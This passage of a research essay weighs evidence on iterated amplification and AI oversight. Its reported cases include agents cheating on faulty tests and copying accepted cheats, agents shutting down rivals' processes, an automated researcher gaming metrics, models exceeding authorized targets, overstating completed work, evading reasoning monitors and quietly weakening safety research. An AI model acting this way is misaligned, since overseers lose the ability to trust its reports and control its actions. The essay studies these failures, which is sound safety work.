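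A hand-written program split each question into easier ones. To find where an item goes after 12 shuffles, the program used the current network to find where it goes after six, then used the network again from that position. The network then trained on the combined answer, without ever seeing the correct answers to the harder questions. Its answers were random at first, but it learned to answer the questions that the program could answer without the network, then progressively harder ones.

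The network trained by amplification learned all five puzzles almost as fast as a network trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas the other network needed tens of millions of correct answers.

This partly answers Yudkowsky's worry about a Go program that has no winner to learn from, because the training succeeded without an outside score. But the program's way of splitting questions gives the right answer whenever the answers to the parts are right, so it served much the same purpose as the rules of Go. Christiano and colleagues said that the experiments provide no evidence on whether people can divide up interesting real problems. They also pointed out that the trained network might solve a puzzle in a completely different way from the program that taught it. That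 helps with speed, but somebody who understands every step of the division may still not understand the resulting model.

### People who see one piece

Ought, a non-profit that studied how to divide up reasoning, tested human judges in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert picked quotations to rebut each step. Each judge saw only one step, and an argument passed only if the judges accepted every step.

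Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 arguments. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. For arguments with two layers of support, the method classified 69 percent of the claims correctly. It accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones.

This modest result depended on the cutoffs for accepting a step, which Ought chose after seeing the data. Two other settings it tried lowered accuracy to 59 and 55 percent. Ought also could not tell whether two layers of support worked better than one.

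The mistakes are more informative than the scores. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which sounds like teenagers. Ebert meant immature people in their twenties, but the evidence was scattered through the review and the second expert could not fit it into a short quotation. Similarly, a critic may spend two paragraphs on the scenes that make a film avant-garde without any single sentence showing it. Ought expected larger arguments to help with such cases.

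An expert who had read the whole review built each argument, so the judges only had to check it. The experiment therefore tests whether limited workers can oversee reasoning, not whether they can produce it.

### Summaries of summaries

OpenAI's work on novels came closer to amplification. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 on books that averaged more than 100,000 words, though the model could read only about 1,500 words at a time. It summarized short passages, then summarized groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the book.

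People trained the model by writing summaries and choosing between pairs of them. They didn't need to read the book, because the model had already summarized its parts. Having them read every book would have cost more than 50 times as much per example. Christiano co-wrote the paper, which treats the method as a form of iterated amplification in which a fixed rule divides the task.

To test the model, people read 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of them from 1 to 7. Just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15 percent received a 5, but the model's summaries were on average much worse than those people wrote.

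The summaries often read like lists of events. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model had seen only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues thought that a fixed division might miss some things altogether, such as resentment that builds through details too small to appear in any chapter summary. Letting the model choose how to divide the book might fix some of these problems, but perhaps not all. Errors also accumulated from one level to the next, and training on the higher levels did not improve the results.

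No worker in this system read a whole book, so the system handled far more material than any one worker could. But a person who has time to read the book still does the job better, and the system lost the things that depend on holding much of the book in mind at once.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Ought's judges sometimes missed a bad step that was in front of them. In *Debate update* (2020), Christiano and the researcher Elizabeth Barnes described a worse problem, in which almost any step a judge looks at is sound. They were testing debate, a method related to amplification in which two AIs argue for different answers and a person judges. They used people as the debaters and gave them physics questions too hard for the judges. The debaters broke their claims into smaller ones until they reached one a judge could decide.

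A dishonest debater could often build an argument that contained a fatal error but gave neither side any way to locate it. They called this an obfuscated argument. Suppose the debater wants to defend a false claim F. The debater picks some statement A that has an even chance of being true, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Claim 1 is wrong if A is false and claim 2 is wrong if A is true, so exactly one of them is wrong, but nobody in the debate knows which. The debater can defend both claims by splitting each in the same way. After ten rounds there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 claims, of which one is false. A judge who checks ten of them at random has about a 1 percent chance of finding it.

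The honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long honest argument. Two honest physics arguments already had about 30 steps each when less than half written out. To rule correctly on their final steps, a judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too demanding.

They had previously hoped that debate or amplification could verify any conclusion supported by an argument that people can follow step by step, however long. They now thought people could trust an argument only if it was small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws would not matter. They believed that many important decisions lack such an argument.

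In the comments, Barnes explained how the problem applies to amplification. A worker may split a question into parts, some of which the model can't answer. The group then gets the wrong answer, and an overseer can't always tell this split from a good one without going through the entire tree of questions.

This is a serious problem for Christiano's scheme because he had hoped that short-lived workers could find a hidden optimizer by examining a theory piece by piece. It also somewhat supports what Yudkowsky said about Go in 2018. Barnes and Christiano noted that experts often have good reason to be confident in an answer they can't justify in steps a layperson could check, because their confidence comes from experience with many similar problems.

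This evidence comes from only a small set of physics problems, though, and Barnes said they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. An expert might well find an argument suspicious, but that helps only if the expert can explain why to the judge.

### A million steps, and 195 steps

Language models have made much larger experiments possible. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used the Tower of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). In this puzzle, a player moves disks between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and language models working alone had made mistakes within a few hundred moves.

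The researchers gave every move to a fresh copy of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, which saw only the general strategy, the previous move and the current position. For each move they collected answers until one answer led by three votes. They threw away answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these often came from faulty reasoning.

Let p be the chance that one answer is right, and suppose that all the wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins the vote with probability

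1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)³).

If p is 0.999, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, and the whole solution is correct about 99.9 percent of the time. Without voting, a million moves would almost certainly include a mistake. The system made no mistakes in the actual run.

This is impressive engineering but provides little evidence about invention, because every copy had the strategy in its instructions. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish having insights from executing them and say that they tested only execution. In effect, they built a working Chinese Room Bureaucracy, with a rulebook written by people who understood the task. They argue that such a system should be safer than one large model, since each copy sees very little and is easy to audit. That seems right when somebody trustworthy has written the plan. They also tried letting agents decide for themselves how to split up the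 multiplication of large numbers, with promising early results.

The vote works only if the copies make different mistakes. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried single moves with voting on another puzzle, in which two rows of checkers must swap places. With 13 checkers on each side, the puzzle takes only 195 moves. They too put the strategy in the instructions.

OpenAI's o4-mini got most moves right nearly every time. On a few hard ones, it was wrong more than half the time and kept making the same mistake, so extra votes made the wrong move more likely to win. With voting, it solved the puzzle in 76 percent of runs with 11 checkers a side, 16 percent with 12 and none with 13. Pushkin and Abbé then had the model plan eight moves ahead whenever the copies disagreed about a move, from both the current position and the previous one. This solved the 13-checker puzzle in 76 percent of runs.

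Christiano's plan to repeat a safety check many times has the same weakness if the overseer has a blind spot. But Pushkin and Abbé found that different models get stuck on different moves, so a mixed group of overseers might do better. Their remedy also gave each worker a longer view of the task, which fits the 2018 commenter's suspicion that ten-minute shifts were too short.

### Teams that have to plan for themselves

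Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments in which agents had to work out how to cooperate. In the experiment most relevant to the dispute, groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two investments, and then voted. The facts they all knew favored the worse option. Each agent also knew a fact the others didn't, and these private facts made the other option clearly better.

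A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. When the knowledge was divided among a group, groups running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups running other models did so between 17 and 36 percent of the time. Most groups did worse than a coin toss because the shared facts pointed to the wrong choice. Since the same models succeeded when one agent had all the facts, the loss comes from dividing the knowledge. The Mythos 5 result suggests that better workers lose less from this division.

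Agents do better when the parts of a job hardly depend on each other. Anthropic asked 45 agents with a shared forum to look for security flaws in 15 open-source programs. The agents built their own tools, specialized in different kinds of flaw and found 266. Separate agents that could not communicate found 21, using about a quarter as much computation. But the separate agents were told to search only the core of each program, and in those areas the two methods used about the same amount of computation per flaw. Working together helped the agents decide where to look, but one agent can find and understand a flaw without knowing about the other flaws.

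A large program is harder to divide because each part affects the rest. Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to create a text-based fantasy game. Some teams organized themselves, some had assigned roles, and some had one agent acting as chief executive. The team structure made little difference, and all the games were bad. With older models, 80 agents proposed between 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but merged few of them, since the changes often conflicted. Several newer models avoided conflicts by rarely editing each other's files. Only the most recent model, Sonnet 5, shared files and still merged most of its work.

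Copies of a model also tend to think alike. In an early run of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their line of work. Adding copies to a team may therefore add fewer ideas and fewer independent checks than adding people would.

| Task | Who made the plan | Who understood the whole | Could one worker do it with more time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffles, routes and similar puzzles | Programmers | The programmers | Yes |
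| Claims about film reviews | An expert | The expert | Yes, by reading the review |
| Summaries of novels | Researchers, with a fixed rule | Nobody | A person did it better |
| Tower of Hanoi and checkers | Researchers | Every copy had the full strategy | Yes, with a short program |
| Choices with private facts | The agents | Nobody at first | One agent with all the facts did better |
| Security flaws | The agents | Nobody needed to | Probably |
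| Fantasy game | Mostly the agents | Probably nobody | Not tested |

None of these groups produced an idea that was beyond each of its members individually, so the experiments don't resolve the case of Hessian-free optimization. They also don't show that a group can't produce such an idea, because the puzzles came with a strategy and nobody asked the teams that planned for themselves to discover a new concept.

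### Whether good workers make a good group

Researchers can test more directly whether well-behaved agents make a well-behaved group. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a computer system that could run only a limited number of jobs. Each agent was only trying to get its own work done, but they had no way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that requested a turn 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117.

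Conflicting instructions had worse results. Anthropic told three copies of a model to translate the same program into three different languages, without mentioning the other copies. The agents soon assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's processes, locked each other's accounts and disguised their own code as a rival's. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of the runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Developers using amplification could accidentally set workers against each other by dividing a task carelessly.

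The largest study of this kind, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), examined cheating in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 percent of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that kept a record of every member's submissions. After seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent of agents cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that had seen only honest work.

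Imitation explains only part of the cheating. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that code would be accepted if it passed the tests. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they received that sentence, while agents in teams without it cheated in 4 of 68. So part of the problem was an incentive that could also lead an agent working alone to cheat.

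An overseer can recognize nearly every cheat and still fail to stop cheating from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated as well. Vaid suggests that agents take an accepted cheat as permission, but that any cheat also shows them a method that works. Christiano had warned in 2018 that some ideas might spread through a group just because they are good at spreading.

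Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds, but reached only 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings. In teams, a warning helped much less once the record listed the cheat as accepted, and 82 percent of agents still cheated.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time instead of copying the cheat. This favors Christiano's hope that sufficiently good workers can stay good in a group. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the result may depend on the setting. About four-fifths of Vaid's agents ran on a single model, all of them worked on the same kind of problem, and Vaid planted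 the first cheat in most of the experiments.

Developers could try to stop bad habits from spreading by keeping workers apart. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents who started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39 percent. But the checkers players needed to see more than one move, and the groups with private facts failed because they did not pool what they knew. If developers let workers share more to make the group more capable, they also make it easier for bad habits to spread.

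## Evidence on whether alignment lasts from one model to the next

Christiano's induction also needs each new model to be as well aligned as whatever supervised it. Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this training step in 2018 with almost no data. AI companies now release a new model every few months and use older ones to help train and check it, so researchers can study which traits pass from one generation to the next.

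### Model N and model N+1

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned". In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he argued that the hard part of alignment is still to come. People can still read a record of what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable, so developers can find and correct most problems. Developers will lose this check once models do things too complicated for people to follow.

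A commenter on the post made an argument much like Christiano's induction. If model N is aligned, it can help developers align model N+1, which is only slightly smarter. For most of its training, N+1 is less capable than N, so developers can give it good values early and then preserve them. The commenter took Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as the base case.

This version leaves out amplification, which was meant to keep the overseer more capable than model N+1. Here model N seems to do much of the overseeing itself, and N+1 becomes more capable than N before training ends.

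Yudkowsky rejected the base case. Hubinger had compared what Claude 3 Opus and a typical person would each want if they knew more and had thought for much longer. He found it a close call and said he would probably pick Claude. Yudkowsky answered that Opus 3 had come "not more than one millionth" of the way to matching the person. He expects the model to have strange preferences of its own underneath the character it plays, none of which would lead to anything people want if the model had far more options.

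Hubinger said the answer depends on the details of the comparison. He expects Claude to leave most such questions to people, which would count in its favor. Someone objected that, by that standard, a rock with "just ask Evan" written on it would do even better.

Even if Yudkowsky is right about this, Christiano's induction requires the first model only to do no harmful optimization, which is a much weaker requirement than having wishes that would remain good after unlimited reflection. No test of how Claude 3 Opus behaves today can settle what it would want if it had far more power.

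Hubinger called the commenter's plan the main hope and gave it a reasonable chance, but he doubted that the steps would stay small. He wrote that AI progress is smooth but exponential. If ability goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, the gaps between successive models are 1, 2 and 4.

Another commenter asked why one shouldn't take the logarithm, which makes all the gaps equal. Ratings based on how often one model beats another had been rising roughly in a straight line. Hubinger pointed instead to the length of tasks AI can complete and to AI companies' revenue, which both grow exponentially.

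The right scale depends on why oversight fails. If an overseer misses flaws because the new model outwits it, the odds of one model beating another are a sensible measure, and equal gaps in ratings mean the same risk in each generation. If the overseer misses flaws because there is more to check, such as a million lines of code instead of a thousand, the risk could grow with each generation even if progress is smooth.

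Hubinger also explained how one undetected alignment failure could carry over to later models. A misaligned model that is far too weak to take over may still help design its successor. If it aligns the successor to itself instead of to people, it can leave the takeover to a later model.

### Weaker models training stronger ones

OpenAI ran the first large test of whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers.

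They measured the share of the gap that the weak labels recovered:

(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model).

If the weak model scores 60 percent and the strong model could score 80 percent, a strong model that scores 70 percent after training on the weak model's labels has recovered half of the gap.

On 22 sets of language tasks, the largest models often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, they recovered over 40 percent when the supervisor was close in size, but almost nothing when it was tiny. The worst results came from the task most like alignment, predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. There the strong model usually recovered about 10 percent, and almost never more than 20 percent, even when the supervisor was not much smaller.

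Burns and colleagues also tested small steps. They put two models of intermediate size between the weakest and the strongest, and had each model in the chain label training examples for the next. This helped considerably in chess, helped only slightly on the language tasks and did not help with predicting people's preferences. Small steps help when supervision gets worse as the gap between the two models widens, as it did in chess, but they change little when supervision is poor even across a small gap.

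Later work on chains is no more encouraging. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, used a different method, in which the student writes its own solutions to mathematics problems and a teacher scores them word by word. Students always outperformed smaller teachers. But a student with 3 billion parameters scored 60.4 percent after training with a chain of intermediate teachers and 61.4 percent after training with the smallest teacher alone. For a student with 14 billion parameters, the scores were 76.8 and 77.7 percent.

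These differences are small, and the experiment measured mathematical skill, not values. The results from later in training are more worrying for Christiano's scheme. When students trained for too long, their accuracy sometimes fell while the score the teacher gave them kept rising, most clearly with the smallest teacher. An overseer that relied on such a score would have approved of a student that was getting worse.

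*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger gains in alignment when the two models were closer in size. That supports keeping each step small, but it doesn't show that many small steps work better than one large one.

These results may also depend partly on what the strong models learned before the supervisor trained them. Burns and colleagues pointed out that the strong models had already been trained on a great deal of human writing, including text related to the tasks, so the weak labels may only have drawn out what the models had already learned. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of partly trained language models and found that the effect appears fairly abruptly once a model has had enough of this early training. They also showed mathematically that the student's improvement eventually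 stalls at a level set by the supervisor's bias.

One of the best methods that Burns and colleagues found rewards the strong student model for keeping its confident answers when they conflict with the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. The method works when the student is already disposed to answer correctly and the supervisor's errors come only from ignorance, but it would be dangerous to train a model with goals of its own this way.

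### Models that do the alignment research

A more literal way for model N to help align model N+1 is to invent the training method. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the researchers first spent seven days adjusting four existing methods on a set of chatbot answers and recovered 23 percent of the gap. The agents recovered 97 percent in five days, for about $18,000.

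The models being trained were small. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. The idea depended on the large model already having clear preferences between answers, but those preferences were too weak on Anthropic's data to help.

The agents also cheated. On the mathematics problems, they found that the most common answer was usually correct, so they could score well without using the weak supervisor. Wen and colleagues caught such tricks because they had the correct answers and knew what the experiment was for. Christiano's induction has to work in later rounds where nobody has the correct answers.

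### The best size of step

In the contests that Engels and colleagues studied, smaller steps help only up to a point, and their formula implies a best size. Suppose an overseer has a large advantage over a system of equal ability, and loses to it with some small probability C. Suppose also that both sides gain from general ability at the same rate. If the final system is D rating points above the first overseer and developers cover the distance in n equal steps, the total risk is roughly

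n × C × 10^(D/400n).

The last factor is the penalty for overseeing something more capable. The total is lowest when

n = D × ln(10)/400, or about D/174.

The best step is therefore about 174 points. A player with that lead wins about 73 percent of contests. Suppose the overseer loses to an equal once in 10,000 contests and the final system is 1,000 points ahead. Covering that gap in one step then fails about 3 percent of the time, compared with about 0.16 percent for six steps and about 1 percent for a hundred.

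This model supports Christiano's approach over a single leap, but it gives no reason to want progress to be as smooth as possible. Developers who release a slightly better AI every month could use only every sixth one, for example, as the next overseer.

The result also depends on the task. In debate, extra ability helped the judge but not the debater, and the same pattern held in the role-played escape from a laboratory. When the task was hiding flaws in computer code, however, extra ability helped the attacker more than the inspector. For that task, two steps were best over a middle range of gaps, and a single step was best beyond it. The attacker's advantage is less alarming than it sounds, because stronger attackers won mainly by writing flawed code that ran properly. They were no better than weaker models at hiding a working flaw.

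Engels and colleagues also calculated how long control would last if developers had to repeat the whole process regularly. If each repetition has a 1 percent chance of losing control for good and one happens every two months, the chance of still being in control falls to 50 percent after about eleven and a half years. With a 5 percent chance each time, that takes a little over two years. These figures assume every repetition is equally risky and independent of the others.

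### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation might also pass on traits that nobody can see in the training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and replicates it. The researchers tell a teacher model to love cats, then ask it only to continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains more than numbers and punctuation, and train a student model on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student sometimes names the cat.

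*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) describes the theory behind this. Suppose the student starts with the same weights that the teacher had before acquiring its trait, and call the change in the teacher's weights Δ. Let J record how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. If the student tries to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first adjustment is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that adjustment and Δ is

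ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²,

which can't be negative. Matching the teacher on any data therefore moves the student toward the teacher, or at worst sideways. The theory covers only the first adjustment, and a real training run makes thousands.

In amplification, an overseer could read every training example, find nothing wrong, and still pass a flaw to the next model. The calculation applies equally to good traits.

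Nief and colleagues think the effect is too fragile to matter much. It appeared when they trained a small add-on to the student's weights, and was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size, but it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. Before training, one student named the wolf in 9 percent of its answers. After training, it did so in 50 percent when the instructions matched the ones from training, but in only 13 percent when the researchers left them out.

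*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that the effect doesn't require the teacher and student to have the same starting weights, training text, size or architecture. A company therefore can't assume that building each model from scratch protects it from this effect.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) tested teachers that gave bad medical and sports advice, rather than teachers with a harmless animal preference. Students became more misaligned but remained less misaligned than their teachers. An aligned teacher could also repair a misaligned student, even with the same kind of data that had caused the problem, so the teacher's alignment mattered more than the content of the data.

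This is fairly good news for the training step in Christiano's induction, since it suggests that an aligned overseer tends to make its student more aligned. But it also makes the base case more important, because a hidden flaw in the first model could weaken over several rounds or persist, and developers could not tell which by inspecting the training data.

### Misalignment that begins with cheating

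A model can also become misaligned even if its teacher is aligned. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to cheat on tasks during reinforcement learning could become misaligned much more broadly. Hubinger says this happened in training environments that Anthropic used for real products, and calls the resulting misalignment egregious. Inoculation prompting is a partial remedy. Developers tell the model during training that cheating is allowed in this case, so it has less reason to learn that it is the kind of model that breaks rules.

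This partly resembles Yudkowsky's warning about inner optimizers, because training produced aims that nobody had asked for. But Hubinger thinks developers have met only the easy version of the problem. The models stated their bad intentions in their reasoning and misbehaved in invented scenarios designed to tempt them.

Hubinger gave two reasons to expect a harder version of the problem, and neither depends on a sudden jump in ability. First, present models mostly play characters they learned from human writing, and a misaligned character often behaves like a villain in a story. A more capable model can play a more capable character, which may be much better at hiding. Second, developers are starting to train models on long tasks such as running a business, where gathering money and influence earns a higher score. In early 2024 he put the chance of catastrophe from this kind of training at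 20 to 25 percent, and he still considers it the most worrying route.

### When the next model is worse

OpenAI's 2026 models show that alignment can change unevenly from one model to the next. In its safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI found that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended when writing software. The next generation did much better. When OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks with the usual safeguards switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

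The trend reversed again with GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing hard tasks without help, but less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The model had become more persistent, which helps with long tasks but also makes it more likely to ignore a limit.

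GPT-6 Astra's perfect score also calls for some caution. OpenAI judged the model less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety rules, but found that models of its class could evade monitors that read their reasoning if researchers told them to try. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had quietly done weaker work on some safety research, a pattern it had not found in GPT-5.6 Sol.

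These cases show that a small step from one model to the next does not preserve alignment by itself, though Christiano never claimed that it would. OpenAI's testers found the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra and the company shelved the model, which is roughly what his inductive argument requires of an overseer. It is impossible to tell from the record how many problems testers missed.

The cases are also quite different from the hidden goals and decisive takeover that Yudkowsky predicted. A model that overstates what it has done, or uses a tool without permission, may just be doing what earned high scores in training. The weaker work on safety research comes closer to his prediction, because the model did not disclose it, but it was far from an attempt to take over.

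### How far this is from amplification

Developers today first pretrain a model to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people, and then train it with reinforcement learning. Amplification would instead train each model to imitate a group built from the previous model.

Pretraining is the stage most like the imitation that Yudkowsky distrusted in 2018, and it has gone better than he feared. Hubinger and his coauthors argued in early 2023 that training only to predict should produce a predictor, not an agent with goals. Hubinger says this has held up as models have grown, and he has lowered his estimate of the risk of catastrophe from pretraining alone from 5–10 percent to 1–5 percent. Yudkowsky can reply that nobody has seen what process produces the imitation, but the models have had many chances to misbehave, and most of the trouble Hubinger describes came from reinforcement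 learning.

That only partly helps Christiano's case. His scheme was meant to avoid rewarding a model for results regardless of how it gets them, so failures caused by such rewards aren't direct evidence against it. But companies rely on reinforcement learning because it makes models more capable, and a safer method would have to compete with it.

An older model also seems limited in how much it can shape a newer one. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) trained student models by combining guidance from a weaker teacher model with rewards for answers that a program could check. The students learned faster, but their answers stayed closer in style to those of models trained on the rewards alone than to their teachers' answers. If values behave like style, an aligned older model could speed up a newer model's training without having much influence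 on the newer model's values.

The weak-to-strong studies also differ from amplification in that their supervisors are less capable than the models they train. Poor results with weak supervisors therefore help explain why Christiano wanted amplification, but they don't show that it would fail. The studies of hidden traits are more relevant to distillation, because the student in them learns from a teacher's outputs, as it would in his scheme. Researchers could test the induction itself by planting a flaw in the first model of a long series, training each later model on the work of a group built from the previous model, and checking whether any group finds the flaw.
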